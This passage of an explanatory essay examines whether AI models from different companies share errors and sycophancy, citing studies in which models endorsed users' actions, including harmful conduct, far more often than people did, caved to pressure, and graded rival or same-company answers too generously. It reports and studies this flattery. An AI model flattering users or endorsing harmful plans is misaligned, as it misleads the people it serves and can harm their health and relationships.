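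Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters under the effective-number formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77). Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Spiro's estimate for the models is about 1.3, which is the maximum for models with this correlation, however many there are.

The contrast with people is probably too strong, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when their misjudgements are unrelated. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 25% and another 35%. If it happens, both forecasts were much too low, and if it does not, both were too high, even though one forecaster underestimated the chance and the other overestimated it. If every event had a 30% chance and forecasters' misjudgements were independent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the correlation between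 their errors would be 0.90. Spiro also took the human range from a 2014 paper rather than calculating it for people who forecast the same 568 events.

All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. Spiro's paper is a single-author preprint about models that companies have since replaced, but Kohli's more recent work on AI judges also suggests shared faults. The nine judges were unanimously wrong far more often than independent judges would have been.

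Spiro suggests several reasons why separate companies' models might make similar mistakes, including overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but the study could not separate them. There is weak evidence that the models picked up mistakes from human-written training text. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus had overestimated the likelihood of events in roughly the same subject areas as the models later did, though the comparison covers only five areas.

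### Do different companies' models flatter alike?

Shared factual errors don't show whether models also share a habit of pleasing people, since a model that errs on facts may still be firm with its users. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic of the 11 approved far more often than people did.

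The 49% excludes replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. It seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the published chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. If the gap is in percentage points, the models endorsed close to 87% of the actions on which they took a side. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so they do not cover the newest models.

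Models from seven companies can acquire the same habit without sharing weights, because training on approval multiplies the odds of a flattering answer in each of them. Suppose three companies start with models that endorse the man's decision to stop his medicine in 5%, 10% and 20% of conversations. If all three train on users with the same slight preference for agreement, as strongly as in the earlier example where the rate rose from 10% to 45%, their rates become 28%, 45% and 65%. The models still differ, but all of them now approve far more often, and a user who compares them might think the 28% model is strict.

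A habit can also pass from one developer's models to another's through training data. OLMo, for example, learned to give in to objections by training on answers that a Qwen model had written.

Competition between companies therefore protects people better against some faults than others. A botched update like the one of April 2025 affects only the customers of the company that released it, but a habit that users everywhere reward can appear in every company's model, at different times and to different degrees.

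A second opinion from another company's model could still help if the models flatter people in different cases. The 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested cleared, on average, 51% of the Reddit posters whom the community had judged in the wrong. If three models each cleared 51% of these posters independently, 87% of the posters would hear at least one objection. If all three cleared the same posters, only 49% would. The average rates are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

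### What people do with approval

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. One used live conversations about participants' own conflicts. In the other two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or did not. Those whose reply took their side rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or put things right. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. Of those whose reply had not taken their side, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose reply had.

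Across the experiments, people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the model. Telling participants that a reply came from a person raised their ratings of it, but approval distorted their judgement just as much as when the reply came from an AI. A flattering doctor could presumably mislead a patient in the same way.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified. An assistant that weighed both sides might lose fewer users than these numbers suggest. But it might influence them less, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

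### Whether competition rewards candour

Users can change assistants in a few minutes, while a patient who leaves a doctor may have to register elsewhere and wait for an appointment. Users can also benefit from choosing well, since the best of the eight models Pulipaka and colleagues tested gave way to pressure less than half as often as the worst.

People sometimes change assistants for reasons other than the answers they get. Infobae reports that Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also run Super Bowl advertisements promoting Claude as an ad-free chatbot. A company might also win customers with a reputation for telling the truth, especially businesses that lose money on bad advice.

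Competition among models can reduce flattery only if users recognise it, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. A man whose assistant supports his plan to stop his medicine is unlikely to switch to one that tells him to call his prescriber. The researchers think it unlikely "that market forces alone will mitigate" the effects they found.

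A company that makes its assistant more candid could lose business. Suppose two assistants share a market equally and one stops flattering. If the 13% difference in people's stated willingness to return translated directly into use, the candid assistant's share would fall to about 47%. Ratings on a seven-point scale are a poor guide to behavior, but companies care about much smaller changes than this. An executive with a goal like the 5% rise in daily users in OpenAI's October 2025 memo has good reason to worry about an update that makes the assistant less pleasant.

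Doctors and general practices also compete for patients and ratings, and patients slightly reward doctors who prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. But a profession has many members, and some will resist the pressure to please. Suppose each adviser, whether a doctor or a company, has an independent 10% chance of resisting. Among 1,000 doctors, about 100 would resist. Among three companies, the chance that at least one would is 27%, and that company might have the fewest users.

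When someone asks one assistant after another for permission, an assistant that refuses loses the conversation, and perhaps the customer, to one that gives in.

Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Unlike voluntary restraint, such a rule would apply to every company, so none would have to fear losing users to a more flattering rival. The limits on opioid prescriptions worked similarly. A patient who disliked the New York hip surgeons' 20-tablet limit could not get a larger prescription from another surgeon at the same hospital.

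The test could itself make the models more alike. If every company trained its model to pass the same public test, all the models might learn to avoid flattery in the situations it covers but still flatter in others. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping some of the test conversations secret and changing them regularly.

### Variety by design

A single company can also offer different versions of its assistant, most simply by letting users choose a personality. But Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that changing the tone does little. In one experiment they wrote each reply in a neutral, machine-like style and in the style of a close friend, with the same verdict in both. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A blunt assistant that approved of the man's plan would be no safer for him than a warm one that did.

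A setting that changed the assistant's verdicts, such as the accuracy-first prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, would offer real variety. But if companies made it optional, it would mostly be chosen by people who already wanted criticism. Patients who pick their own doctors sort themselves similarly, though a patient can also get a strict doctor who happens to be on duty.

Another method is to release an update in stages. If OpenAI had limited the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 to 5% of users for the first week, and had taken just as long to notice the problem and withdraw it, the exposure would have equaled about five hours of full use instead of four days. Five per cent of users was then 25 million people, so plenty of users could still have complained.

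Staged releases work best against faults that people dislike. If the first 5% of users are pleased with a flattering update, the company will see good ratings and release it to everyone. The staging delays the harm by a few weeks but does not prevent it, unless staff use that time to compare how users with and without the update are doing.

A company could also combine several models, such as by having one check another's answers. This works less well when both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues had leading models grade other models' answers and found that the graders marked some wrong answers as correct because they had chosen the same ones. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, and some overestimated models from their own company most of all. A company that wants a second model to review its assistant's conversations would do better to choose one from a rival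 company and compare a sample of its judgments with those of clinicians.

A less accurate second model can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose an assistant estimates a patient's risk of relapse with an error whose standard deviation is 10 points. Averaging its estimate with that of an equally accurate model reduces the standard deviation to 9.4 points if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.77. Averaging it with the estimate of a less accurate model, whose error has a standard deviation of 12 points, reduces it to 8.5 points if the correlation is only 0.2.

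Finding such a partner takes measurement, because a model's name or maker may not indicate how independent it is. Bradley found that Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct gave wrong answers quite unlike those of every other model in his comparison. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, did not stand out. A company that relied on the difference would have had to measure it again after the update.

How a system uses its models' answers can matter more than how many models it has. If it warns a user about his plan whenever at least one of three independent models does, it will miss fewer bad plans than a single model would. It will also give more unnecessary warnings. If each model objects to one good plan in ten, 27% of people with good plans will get an objection. But if the system shows the user whichever answer people like him tend to rate highest, and they prefer approval, it will approve his plan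 more often than a single model would.
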